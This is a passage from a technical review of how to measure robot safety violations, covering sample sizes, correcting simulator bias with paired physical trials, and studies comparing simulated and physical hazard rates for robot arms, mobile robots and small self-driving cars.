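These are one-sided limits, which allow a 5% chance of error in one direction. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between both ends, so its limits are wider. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided interval for 20 successes in 20 trials, which show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%. Calculated the same way, 30 trials without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as 11.6%.

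To show that the violation rate is below 1%, an operator needs 299 trials if none of them contains a violation, but 473 if one does. AutoEval's automated station completed about 850 trials in 24 hours. At that speed, the 2,995 trials in the last row would take three and a half days. Measuring the violation rate only in runs where the arm engages leaves fewer trials to count. If the arm engages in only 12 of its 30 runs and never violates the property in those, its violation rate once engaged could still be as high as 22%.

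The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For example, thirty runs with the same dry cup on the same morning provide little evidence about runs with wet cups.

Comparing two rates takes more trials than bounding one. Suppose millions of simulated runs put the violation rate at 5%, but the real rate is 10%. An operator needs about 185 physical trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For success rates, Abuelsamen calculates that estimating one rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials, and that 20 trials per policy are too few to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. With matched starting conditions, 57 pairs of trials are enough to distinguish them if the two policies get different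 results in 30% of the pairs. McNemar's test, which is used for this comparison, uses only the pairs in which the results differ.

Each trial provides more information if it records a quantity, such as clearance, instead of a pass or a fail. The arm in the previous section has an average clearance of 0.62 m in simulation and 4 cm less in reality, which raises its violation rate from 0.13% to 2.3%. There is a 50% chance that 30 physical runs will include no violations. But if the clearance varies by 4 cm from run to run, 30 runs determine its average to within about 1.5 cm, so a 4 cm shift would be obvious. Converting that shift into a violation rate is harder, because the rate depends on how often unusually small clearances occur, and 30 runs contain hardly any of those.

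Abuelsamen reports that the same idea greatly reduces the number of trials needed to compare success. Snyder and colleagues graded how far each run got and checked the evidence as results came in, instead of fixing the number of trials beforehand. Establishing one difference took 18 graded trials, compared with 80 pass-or-fail trials.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and physical ones are accurate but few. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining them. Scientists have used it to classify galaxies, for example, with a computer's guesses for a large number of images and human labels for a few. For a robot, it works as follows:

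1. Draw a large number N of starting conditions from the range that the robot will face, run the policy on all of them in simulation, and average the results.
2. Pick n of these conditions at random and run the policy on the physical robot as well.
3. In each of the n pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the simulated average.

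If s is a simulated result and y a real one, each of them 1 for a violation and 0 for none, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ s_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − s_i)

The second term, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias. If the simulated violation rate is 5 percentage points too low on average, the rectifier adds about 5 points back. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise because the differences y − s vary more from pair to pair. When N is large, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is close to √(Var(y − s)/n). The simulator helps only if y − s varies less than y.

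Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects, and called the result SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They evaluated two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The other was a version of π0 trained on seven objects. They scored each run's progress from 0 to 1, with a successful grasp, for example, earning 0.5.

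The team put much of its work into making the paired simulated and physical trials agree. A policy can succeed from one starting position and fail from another a centimetre away, so the team ran 20 slightly different simulations for each physical starting position and averaged the results. They also used the same random seeds in simulation and reality.

For the tomato policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to the 60 pairs reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim saved over 25% of the physical trials needed to get an equally narrow interval from physical trials alone. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. Adding simulations beyond a few thousand made no difference, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

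When the team left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and physical results dropped to about −0.05, and SureSim no longer did better than physical trials alone. The simulator evidently predicted which positions were hard, but not which runs from the easier ones would fail. Operators can expect the same problem with a policy that is already fairly safe, because little then distinguishes the runs that go wrong.

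What SureSim shows about safety is also limited because it scored progress, not violations. In addition, its guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, but the team took them from a public library and removed those that looked too different.

### Why the violations must fall on the same runs

Suppose the operator of the mobile arm runs 50 pairs and finds 5 violations in reality and 2 in simulation. In a further 10,000 simulated runs, the violation rate is 5%. The average difference in the pairs is (5 − 2)/50, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the real violation rate is 5% + 6% = 11%.

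The precision of this estimate depends on which runs contain the two simulated violations. Simulation and reality differ in only 3 of the 50 pairs if both violations are in runs that also go wrong in reality, but in 7 if both are in runs that go well.

| Information used, with 5 violations in 50 physical trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Physical trials alone | 4.2 |
| 2 simulated violations, both in runs that also fail in reality | 3.4 |
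| 2 simulated violations, one of them in such a run | 4.4 |
| 2 simulated violations, neither in such a run | 5.2 |
| 5 simulated violations, none in such a run | 6.3 |

The 50 pairs are worth about 80 physical trials if both violations are in the right runs, but only 33 if both are in the wrong runs. In the second case, the operator would have done better to ignore the simulator. The simulator in the last row gives the worst estimate of all, even though its violation rate in these pairs is exactly right, at 10%. A simulator has to predict which runs go wrong to save physical trials, and matching the violation rate is not enough to do that.

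The operator can limit the damage by giving the simulator a weight w, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = w · (1/N) Σ s_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − w·s_i)

With w = 0, this is the result of the physical trials alone, and with w = 1 it is the ordinary corrected estimate. For large N, the variance per pair is Var(y) − 2w·Cov(y, s) + w²·Var(s), which is smallest at

w = Cov(y, s) / Var(s)

At this weight, the variance is Var(y)·(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. If both simulated violations fall on the right runs, the best weight is 0.94 and the standard error stays at 3.4 points. If both fall on the wrong runs, the best weight is close to zero and the standard error is 4.2 points instead of 5.2, the same as without the simulator.

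However, the weight is calculated from the same few violations, so it is uncertain too. If one of the two well-placed violations moved to a different run, the best weight would drop from 0.94 to 0.42. Badithela and colleagues tested a similar weighted method on two versions of a simulator, one of which stood in for reality. As they added simulated runs, the method's intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. As a safer option, they suggest calculating one interval with the simulator and another without it, and dividing the permitted chance of error between the two.

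A simulator that finds far too few violations saves few physical trials, even with the best weight. If the real arm violates a property in 10% of runs and the simulated arm in 4%, the squared correlation ρ² can be at most 0.375, and it reaches that limit only if the real arm also fails in every run where the simulated arm does. If the simulated arm violates the property in only 1% of runs, the limit is 0.09, so the simulator saves at most 9% of the physical trials.

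Small studies can make the correction look better than it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Beyond Binary Success*, estimated how often π0.5 succeeds at a delicate grasping task, using three sets of 20 pairs. The physical trials alone gave estimates between 55 and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. After correction, the standard deviation was 2.6 points, and the estimates were close to the 65% found in a larger set of physical trials. But simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the average difference over 20 pairs should vary by about 12 points from set to set, more than the 10 points expected from physical trials alone. Even the best weight would have reduced the error by only about 5%, so much of the improvement was probably luck.

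Sometimes engineers can't recreate a physical scene in the simulator, so they have no simulated result to pair with the real one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network's prediction of the real result, based on a description of the scene. The network can learn from simulations, logs of earlier policies and other robots. The correction uses physical trials that the network was not trained on, so a poor network makes the estimate less precise but not biased. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. It will probably do less well for rare violations, since the network has few examples to learn from.

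### When violations are rare

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate would follow a bell curve if the experiment were repeated many times. This normal approximation is poor when there are only a few violations. For example, one violation in 50 trials gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, but a violation rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen recommends for single rates, runs from 0.4% to 10.5% for the same data.

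When an experiment has no violations, the textbook 95% interval has zero width. If the true violation rate is 2%, 36% of experiments with 50 trials will have no violations, and their estimated rate will be exactly 0%. Across all such 50-trial experiments, the interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

Adding a simulator can make this worse. Suppose 100,000 simulated runs give a violation rate of 0.1%, and 50 pairs contain no violations in either simulation or reality. Every difference is then zero, so the rectifier is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. The normal approximation gives a violation rate of 0.1%, plus or minus 0.02 points, but the 50 clean physical trials can't rule out a rate of 5.8%. The low estimate is also the result an operator would most like to see, so it may well go unquestioned.

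SureSim avoids the problem by using intervals that are valid for any number of trials, though they are somewhat wider. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) solves it another way, by treating every possible violation rate as a claim to bet against. This method does not need paired simulator and robot trials.

To test the claim that the violation rate is 10%, the operator imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each physical trial on whether there will be a violation. The odds are set to be fair if the claim is true, so a gambler who stakes everything on a trial without a violation and wins multiplies the money by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so if the gambler reaches 20, the operator can reject the claim at 95% confidence. The confidence interval consists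 of the rates that this test does not reject.

The simulators only affect how the gambler bets. If they predict few violations, the gambler bets heavily on clean runs, and as trials come in, the simulators that have predicted best gain more influence over the bets. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. The operator can also check the result after every trial and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

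Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on three robots, using measures such as how far a four-legged robot moved when a pendulum hit it. Their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared, and 32% narrower when there were at most 30 trials. The average excludes SureSim because it requires paired data, which only one experiment had.

Even perfect simulators would not help much, though, for an arm that has not yet violated a property. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit and stakes everything on each trial against the claim that the violation rate is 10%. After 30 clean trials, the gambler would have 23.6 units, enough to reject the claim. Against any rate below 9.5%, the gambler would have fewer than the 20 units needed to reject it, so the upper limit on the rate is the same as from the 30 physical trials alone.

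## Do violations found in physics simulators recur on physical machines?

Violations that appear in a physics simulator often recur on the physical robot, but a simulation that shows no violations can miss a hazard that is common on the robot. The most detailed evidence comes from hardware trials by Peng and colleagues, who ran three VLAs on two household tasks, both in simulation and on a physical arm. They published the outcome counts for every combination of policy, task and scene, so readers can examine the data behind the correlations they report.

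A simulator can be wrong about a hazard in two ways. A false alarm is a violation that occurs in simulation but not on the robot, and it wastes developers' time. A missed hazard is a violation that occurs on the robot but did not appear in simulation, so it may go undiscovered until it hurts someone.

### Safety rules in temporal logic

Peng and colleagues wrote their safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for how conditions must hold over time. In one task, for example, the robot has to put a lid on a container before carrying it. The rule is

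(on(container, table) W on(lid, container)) ∧ G ¬dropped(container)

Here G means "always" and W means "weak until". The container must stay on the table unless and until the lid is on it, and the robot must never drop it. An ordinary "until" would also require the lid to go on eventually, which is a liveness property.

At every step, the monitors check the simulator's exact positions and contacts against numerical thresholds. Liquid counts as spilled once more than 15% of its particles leave the container. In the two tasks the team also ran on hardware, an object counts as tipped over when it tilts by more than 45 degrees, or 15 degrees if it holds liquid. It counts as dropped once it falls to within 5 cm of the floor.

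The human operator who judged the hardware trials had no such measurements.

### Violations in simulation and on hardware

In the clutter task, the arm picks one object out of crowded tableware. In the drawer task, it clears the path of a drawer and then opens the drawer. In both tasks, nothing may fall or tip over. The three policies were π0.5, π0 and Nvidia's VLA GR00T N1.6, each with extra training on safe demonstrations.

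For each policy and task, the team ran 30 trials in one unchanged scene and 30 in altered scenes, half of them with a different-looking target and half with the objects moved. They ran the same numbers in simulation. The table gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 30, first in simulation and then on the physical arm:

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, unchanged | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
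| Clutter, altered | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Drawer, unchanged | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
| Drawer, altered | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

Every combination with violations in simulation also had violations on hardware, so at this coarse level the simulator produced no false alarms. But it missed hazards in four of the six clutter combinations. The 180 simulated clutter runs had no violations, while the operator counted 57 in 180 physical runs.

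Chance can't explain the difference between the simulated and physical results. Thirty simulated runs without a violation rule out a simulated violation rate above 9.5%, while the real rates in the altered clutter scenes were between 53% and 67%. The benchmark's 5,775 simulated clutter runs, which covered all seven versions of the VLAs that the team tested, also produced no violations.

The difference may come partly from how drops were judged. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands upright on the table, the monitor records nothing because the cup is not near the floor, but an operator might well call that a drop. The difference may also come partly from the scenes, which the team matched only approximately, or from the simulated contact between gripper and cup. Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking the objects in video of the hardware runs and applying the monitor's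 thresholds to the recorded positions.

### What a correlation of 0.09 can show

Across these twelve combinations, the correlation between simulation and hardware is 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. With only twelve points, a rough 95% interval for the violation correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the trials can't rule out a moderate relationship between simulated and real violation rates.

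The interval for task success runs from 0.70 to 0.97, entirely above the one for violations, so the simulator probably predicts success better than safety. Both intervals are likely too narrow, though, because the twelve combinations share three policies and two basic scenes and aren't fully independent.

The clutter results also limit how high the correlation could be. Because the simulator recorded zero violations in all six clutter combinations, its counts don't distinguish the policy that never violated the rule on hardware from the one that violated it 20 times. Even if the simulator had reproduced all six drawer counts exactly, the correlation would have been only 0.52. The zeros don't fully explain the low correlation, though, because it is 0.02 among the six drawer combinations, where the simulator did find violations.

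Separating the unchanged scenes from the altered ones is more informative:

| Scenes | Simulated runs with a violation | Real runs with a violation | Correlation over six combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 of 180 (15%) | 33 of 180 (18%) | 0.79 |
| Altered | 19 of 180 (11%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | −0.80 |

Each correlation is based on only six points, and both 95% intervals just reach zero, so the exact values mean little. The totals are stronger evidence. Altering the scene made the simulated robots slightly safer but made the real ones almost three times as likely to break the rule.

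The results for π0.5 in the clutter task show that a policy can keep succeeding while becoming less safe. When the scene changed in simulation, its successful runs fell from 24 to 18, with no violations before or after. From these results, a developer would have expected the policy to fail more often but harmlessly. On hardware, it succeeded in 26 runs before the change and 27 after, but its violations rose from 0 to 17. In 14 of the 27 successful runs, the arm broke the safety rule while getting the object out.

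In the altered drawer scenes, the ranking of the policies by number of violations reversed completely. GR00T went from the most violations in simulation to the fewest on hardware, and π0.5 did the opposite. Part of the reversal may reflect how often each robot engaged with the task. GR00T failed harmlessly in 25 of its 30 hardware runs, which is consistent with an arm that rarely touched anything. The published hardware counts don't separate runs by engagement, so they can't show whether it contributed to the reversal.

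It isn't clear why the results in altered scenes were so much worse on hardware. In simulation, software changed the target's colour but not its shape, weight or friction, and moved the objects within tested limits. The physical changes may have been larger or introduced other differences, such as new reflections. If so, the comparison exaggerates the simulator's error. But an office kitchen is rearranged every day, so the mobile arm would mostly work in scenes that differ from the one its developers tested.

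These comparisons also use totals, not individual runs. A simulator of this kind can't predict exactly which physical run will go wrong, because it doesn't always reproduce its own runs. When Peng and colleagues ran the same simulated scene twice with the same random seeds, the first images from the overview camera differed in 39% of their pixels because of how the renderer works. Contact then amplified the difference until the two runs had different lengths.

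What did carry over was the type of mistake, such as GR00T's habit of knocking an object over before opening the drawer.

### Keeping clear of obstacles

A robot that only has to avoid obstacles might be easier to simulate than one that handles dishes. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, around eight cylinders. They then ran the policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a larger robot, in a laboratory with the same layout.

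During training, the policy received a one-point penalty for each time step the robot spent within 0.5 m of an obstacle, and the run ended as a collision if the robot came within 0.4 m. The training method limited the average penalty over the worst 10% of runs rather than over all runs, so that rare bad runs would count for more.

| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
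| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Safety rate", all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| "Safety rate", runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues interpret the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins on the physical robot even as its success rate fell. But the collision rate rose almost fivefold. The simulated rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs. The physical rate is better established, since 40 collisions in 500 trials give a 95% interval of about 6 to 11% if the trials were independent.

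The safety rate stayed the same because it measures something else, the share of moments in a recorded run that pass a software check. For each moment, the software calculates the range of actions the policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. It then tries nine actions from this range in a simple model of the robot's motion, for one control step each. The moment passes if none of the nine brings the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle.

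Even runs that ended in a collision scored above 90%, because the robot is far from any obstacle at most moments of a run and those moments pass the check easily. Within the simulator, a higher safety rate also did not mean fewer collisions. A policy trained with no safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4% and collided in 15% of runs, while a policy trained to limit its average cost had a lower safety rate of 97.4% but collided in only 4%. The safety rate may be useful for finding moments when a small sensor error would matter, but it can't replace a record of how close the robot came to an obstacle in each run.

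Clearance is still likely to transfer better than contact. A navigating robot measures its distance to obstacles directly, many times a second, so it can correct errors before they grow. As long as it touches nothing, contact physics doesn't matter, and a safety margin can allow for the remaining errors in distance.

But the margin has to be large enough. In this study, it was the 10 cm between the distance at which the policy began to be penalized and the distance that counted as a collision. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, so a delay of that length that was missing from the simulator would use up the whole margin. He and colleagues name sensor noise and actuation delays as reasons for the lower success rate on hardware, and these could also explain the extra collisions. The change of robot may also have contributed, since a larger body leaves less room at the same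 distance from its sensor.

The study's hardware results also cover only one training method, showing how much its success and collision rates changed between simulation and the laboratory. That method had fewer collisions than six alternatives in simulation, but without collision rates for the alternatives on the Jackal, it is unknown whether the ranking would hold there.

### Training a policy to avoid damage

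Simulated violations can also serve as training data. If a robot learns in simulation to avoid damage and then causes less damage on hardware, the simulator must have modeled something about the hazard correctly. Balaji and colleagues tested this with OOPSIEVERSE, their software for estimating damage.

The software gives every part of every object a health value, which starts at 100. For mechanical damage, it adds up the contact forces on the part and splits them into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating, F∥, and a component at right angles to it, F⊥. The first is large in an impact, while the second is large when something squeezes an object that can't move. The load and the resulting damage in each time step are

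load = α·F∥ + β·F⊥

damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to impacts and to squeezing. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a tight grip. Λ sets how quickly damage accumulates above the threshold. Heat damage is calculated the same way from the number of degrees outside a safe temperature range, and liquid damage from the number of liquid particles touching the object.

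Users set these values by hand for each object. Suppose an egg has a threshold of 10 N, both weights are 1, and Λ is 2 health points per newton. A steady squeeze of 14 N then takes 8 health points from the egg in every time step and destroys it after 13 steps. Because the formula subtracts health per step rather than per second, halving the step length would destroy the egg in half the time unless the user also halved Λ. The health value is therefore only a rough warning signal and does not predict when a real egg would break.

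It was still good enough to train with. The team recorded people operating a simulated arm and discarded every recording in which any object's health fell below 95. They trained one policy on the remaining recordings and another on recordings by operators who had seen no damage information. Both policies then ran on a physical Franka arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Each policy had 20 trials, ten per task:

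| Outcome on the physical arm | Ordinary policy | Policy trained on filtered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

The ordinary policy completed 14 tasks, but only one safely. The other policy completed 15 tasks, 13 of them safely. Unsafe behaviour fell by 60 percentage points, or four-fifths of the original rate, though Balaji and colleagues call this a 60% reduction. With so few trials, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 77 points, but even 30 points would be a large effect.

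The result supports the claim that simulated and physical tests rank one pair of policies in the same order. It doesn't validate the damage model, because a real bottle's health value can't be measured. The researchers judged safety by watching for toppled objects and spilled water.

The improvement may have survived the transfer because the safer policy avoided damage by steering clear of the fragile objects on the shelf. In simulation, the ordinary policy tended to push the cereal box towards them, while the safer one aimed for the side of the shelf that had none. Choosing a different route depends on clearance, so it works even if the simulator computes collision forces badly. A policy that had learned to push a bottle just gently enough would have depended much more on accurate contact forces.

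### Backing away from predicted hazards

Simulated hazards can also be used to train a separate safety system that monitors the policy and intervenes. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for VLAs in *SafeLoop*, leaving the VLAs unchanged.

SafeLoop has two parts, a risk predictor and a small decision network. The predictor uses recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and the VLA's proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur. It makes separate estimates for the robot (collisions, getting stuck, uncontrolled motion) and for objects (drops, toppling, disturbing the wrong object). About once a second, the decision network uses these estimates to choose whether to carry on, save the current position as a safe one, or move the arm back to a saved position. After a retreat, the VLA tries again and may take a different path because its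 actions are partly random.

In simulation, the team ran 24 tasks with 16 random seeds each. With π0 as the VLA, the share of runs with an object hazard fell from 30.2% to 6.8%, and the share with a robot hazard fell from 20.8% to 5.2%. Task success stayed at about 59%. When the system requested a new action from the VLA without first moving the arm back, robot hazards fell only to 16.6%, since an arm that is already wedged against something often stays wedged.

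On a pair of physical arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average, with 25 runs per task, which is close to the reduction in simulation. But Lou and colleagues first trained the risk predictor further on real images that people had labelled for hazards. Only the decision network transferred unchanged, and it receives no images. Its inputs are joint positions, the risk estimates and a few facts such as whether a saved position is available.

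The hardware test therefore supports only the conclusion that a rule for when to retreat, learned in simulation, can work on a physical robot that already recognises danger. It does not establish that a predictor trained only on simulated images would recognise a real cup about to fall. Testing that would require running the original predictor on the physical arms. The similar percentages are also not evidence that simulated and physical rates agree, because the tasks were different.

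Both OOPSIEVERSE and SafeLoop reduced real hazards by a large fraction, even though neither project showed that its simulator predicts hazard rates accurately. This is plausible because each compared a robot with and without a safety measure on the same hardware. If a simulator makes every grip a little too secure, it understates how often both versions drop objects, but the better version may still drop fewer. This doesn't always happen, since the order of the policies reversed in the altered drawer scenes. Researchers are also more likely to publish a safety measure that worked on the robot than one that didn't.

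### Missed hazards and false alarms in driving

Driving researchers studied the same question several years earlier, with simpler systems. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) described traffic scenarios in a formal language, used simulation to find safe and unsafe cases, and staged some of them with a real self-driving car on a test track. Testing both kinds is good practice because it can reveal false alarms as well as hazards the simulation missed. They conclude that simulation is effective for choosing which cases to run on the track, which is a weaker claim than saying that simulated results hold there.

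Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could run many more physical tests because their car was one-sixteenth the size of a real one. It drove around an 11-metre indoor track, which they also recreated in a simulator. They tested three neural networks that steer using camera images, and disturbed those images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. They ran each of the 285 resulting combinations for one lap in simulation and one on the real track.

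The overall failure rates were almost the same. The car left its lane or the track in 69% of simulated laps and 72% of real ones. The rates of serious failures, in which the car left the track and couldn't return, differed more, at 53% in simulation and 67% on the real track. Stocco and colleagues also compared individual laps, scoring each by how badly and how early it went wrong. Simulation and reality agreed in 58% of combinations. The real lap was worse in 27% and the simulated lap in 15%.

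Although overall failure rates were similar in simulation and on the real track, simulation missed some hazards. Of the 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real track. False alarms were rarer. Based on the published totals, about 18 of the 197 combinations that failed in simulation (9%) passed on the real track.

Both percentages depend on how often the real car fails, and these disturbances were so severe that it failed most of the time. The simulator caught about 88% of the real failures and wrongly flagged about 23% of the good laps. If a simulator with the same accuracy tested 10,000 laps of a car that fails in only 1% of them, it would catch 88 of the 100 failures but also flag nearly 2,300 good laps, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. The real car would fail in fewer than 0.2% of the laps that the simulator passed. The small car's 9% and 29% therefore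 don't apply to a safer machine, where false alarms would become the larger problem and each missed hazard would be harder to find.

The direction of the error also depended on the kind of disturbance. In another 36 combinations, the team added a pattern to the camera images, calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated lap was worse than the real one in 16 of these combinations and never better. One network completed all 12 of its real laps under attack but only 4 of its simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the pattern, while clean simulated images leave it intact. This kind of attack was more dangerous in simulation than in reality, so a pass in simulation was fairly reassuring.

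Some of the disagreement may not come from the simulator. The team trained one version of each network on simulated images and another on real images, so each comparison involved two different networks. They also drove only one lap per combination, so a single bad lap could count as a disagreement. The experiment tested only lane keeping on an empty track, which is a very different task from avoiding people in a kitchen.

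The study also found that simulation and reality can agree at each step but differ over a whole run. On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the road differed. The real car took a more jagged path with more corrections, which the researchers attributed to noisy images and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels. The safety rate on the Jackal has the same weakness because it is measured one control step at a time, whereas a collision usually develops over many steps.

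Stocco and colleagues also found a way to catch many of the missed hazards without repeating every test on the track. They ran each network several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its steering commands varied. Wide variation means that the network is unsure. From the 86 combinations that had passed in simulation, they picked those in which this uncertainty was above the median for all simulated laps, leaving 42 to test on the physical car. These included 21 of the 25 real failures. The other four were all serious, with the car leaving the track and unable to return.

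## Why does a realistic image not ensure transfer?

Photorealism, the resemblance between simulated and real images, helps some policies succeed on hardware, and improving it is an obvious way to reduce missed hazards. But a robot can fail even if every simulated image was almost perfect, because its policy also relies on how the picture changes when the robot moves. The usual image scores don't measure action fidelity, which is how correctly simulated observations change in response to the robot's actions.

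### What image-quality scores measure

The simplest scores compare a simulated image with a real photograph of the same scene. *PhyVisGen* (2026), which presents software for generating robot training data, uses three of them to rate its renderer. The first, peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. Images from Isaac Sim scored 16.4 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of about 15% of the full brightness range. The other two scores come closer to human judgement because SSIM compares local structure and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images.

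Often there is no matching photograph. Developers then tend to use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to rate image generators. FID compares two whole collections of images. An image-classification network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the score compares the average and spread of these features in the two collections:

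FID = |m_r − m_s|² + Tr(C_r + C_s − 2(C_r·C_s)^½)

Here m_r and m_s are the average features of the real and simulated images. C_r and C_s are covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better, and it is zero if the averages and covariances match.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues increasingly damaged images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and mixed in pictures from an unrelated collection. FID rose steadily in each case, but all of these flaws are visible in still images.

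FID does not depend on the order of the images or on where the robot was when the camera took them, so shuffling the frames of a simulated run would not change its FID.

Suppose the mobile arm has a camera on its wrist and has to centre a cup in the picture. In the simulator, the cup shifts by 2 pixels for every millimetre the camera moves, so the policy learns to move 0.5 mm per pixel and centres the cup in one step. With the real camera, the cup shifts by 5 pixels per millimetre. An error of 10 mm appears as 50 pixels, so the arm moves 25 mm and ends up 15 mm off on the other side. The next step leaves it 22.5 mm off in the original direction, and the swings keep growing until the arm hits something. Every simulated frame may still be a flawless picture of a cup, and FID will be close to zero if the cup appears equally often in each part of the picture in the simulated and real collections.

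Still images don't reveal delays either. If real images arrive 0.1 s later than simulated ones, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels an extra 10 cm before it can act on each image. The images are still real photographs, so scoring the realism of each one can't reveal the delay. Developers of learned world models also score whole videos. These scores can detect jerky motion, but a smooth video may still show the wrong response to a movement.

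### How a wrong response to movement throws a robot off target

*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a robot arm that moves an ultrasound probe over a phantom, an artificial abdomen with a model liver, kidneys and blood vessels. The policy uses ordinary greyscale ultrasound images to slide and turn the probe until the image shows a chosen cross-section. A separate controller regulates how hard the probe presses.

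Ultrasound is hard to simulate. A physics simulator renders a camera image from the shapes and positions of objects, so the picture shifts automatically when the camera moves. An ultrasound image also depends on how sound scatters and weakens in tissue and on how the scanner processes the echoes. Reproducing these effects accurately takes a lot of computation, so many developers have a neural network generate the images instead. Such a network is not guaranteed to shift a blood vessel by the right amount when the probe moves.

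Qian and colleagues look at image features that matter to the task, such as vessels and organ boundaries. Real ultrasound has a random grain, so the same probe movement doesn't always change these features in the same way. The researchers therefore compare the distribution of changes a movement produces in simulation with the distribution it produces in reality. The mismatch D is the distance between these distributions, and it is zero if they are identical.

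They then derive how the mismatch affects the robot. Let e be the probe's deviation from its target before a step, and m the size of its last movement. The deviations after the step, e_sim in simulation and e_real in reality, are root-mean-square averages over the possible outcomes. The derivation makes four assumptions about what happens near the target:

1. In simulation, every step shrinks the deviation by at least a fixed proportion: e_sim ≤ ρ·e, where ρ is less than 1.
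2. The mismatch has a limited growth rate: D ≤ d₀ + L·m. The constant d₀ covers differences that remain when the probe is still, such as flickering grain, and L is how fast the mismatch grows with movement.
3. The policy makes smaller movements as it gets closer to the target: m ≤ K·e.
4. The mismatch has a limited effect on the next deviation: e_real ≤ e_sim + C·D + B. C is the robot's sensitivity to the mismatch, and B covers all other errors, such as a constant bias in the images or a wrong model of the arm.

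Substituting the first three into the fourth gives

e_real ≤ ρ·e + C·(d₀ + L·K·e) + B = (ρ + C·K·L)·e + (C·d₀ + B)

The real contraction factor, by which the deviation shrinks or grows at each step, is therefore at most ρ + C·K·L. If this is below 1, the deviation shrinks until it is no larger than

(C·d₀ + B) / (1 − ρ − C·K·L)

Constant errors appear only in the numerator, so they make the robot stop farther from its target but don't prevent it from approaching, whereas L raises the contraction factor.

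For example, suppose ρ is 0.8, C·K is 0.01 and the constant errors C·d₀ + B add up to 0.2 mm. If L is 10, the factor is 0.9. A probe that starts 20 mm from its target is at most 2.3 mm away after 40 steps, and the bound approaches 2 mm with further steps. Doubling the constant errors would double that limit to 4 mm. If L is 25, the factor is 1.05, and the bound grows to 165 mm after 40 steps. The robot may still succeed, because the bound is only an upper limit, but success in simulation no longer guarantees it.

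A large L can cause large deviations even when the factor is below 1. When L is 18, the factor is 0.98, and the same constant errors of 0.2 mm can add up to a final deviation of 10 mm.

### Realistic ultrasound images and failed scans

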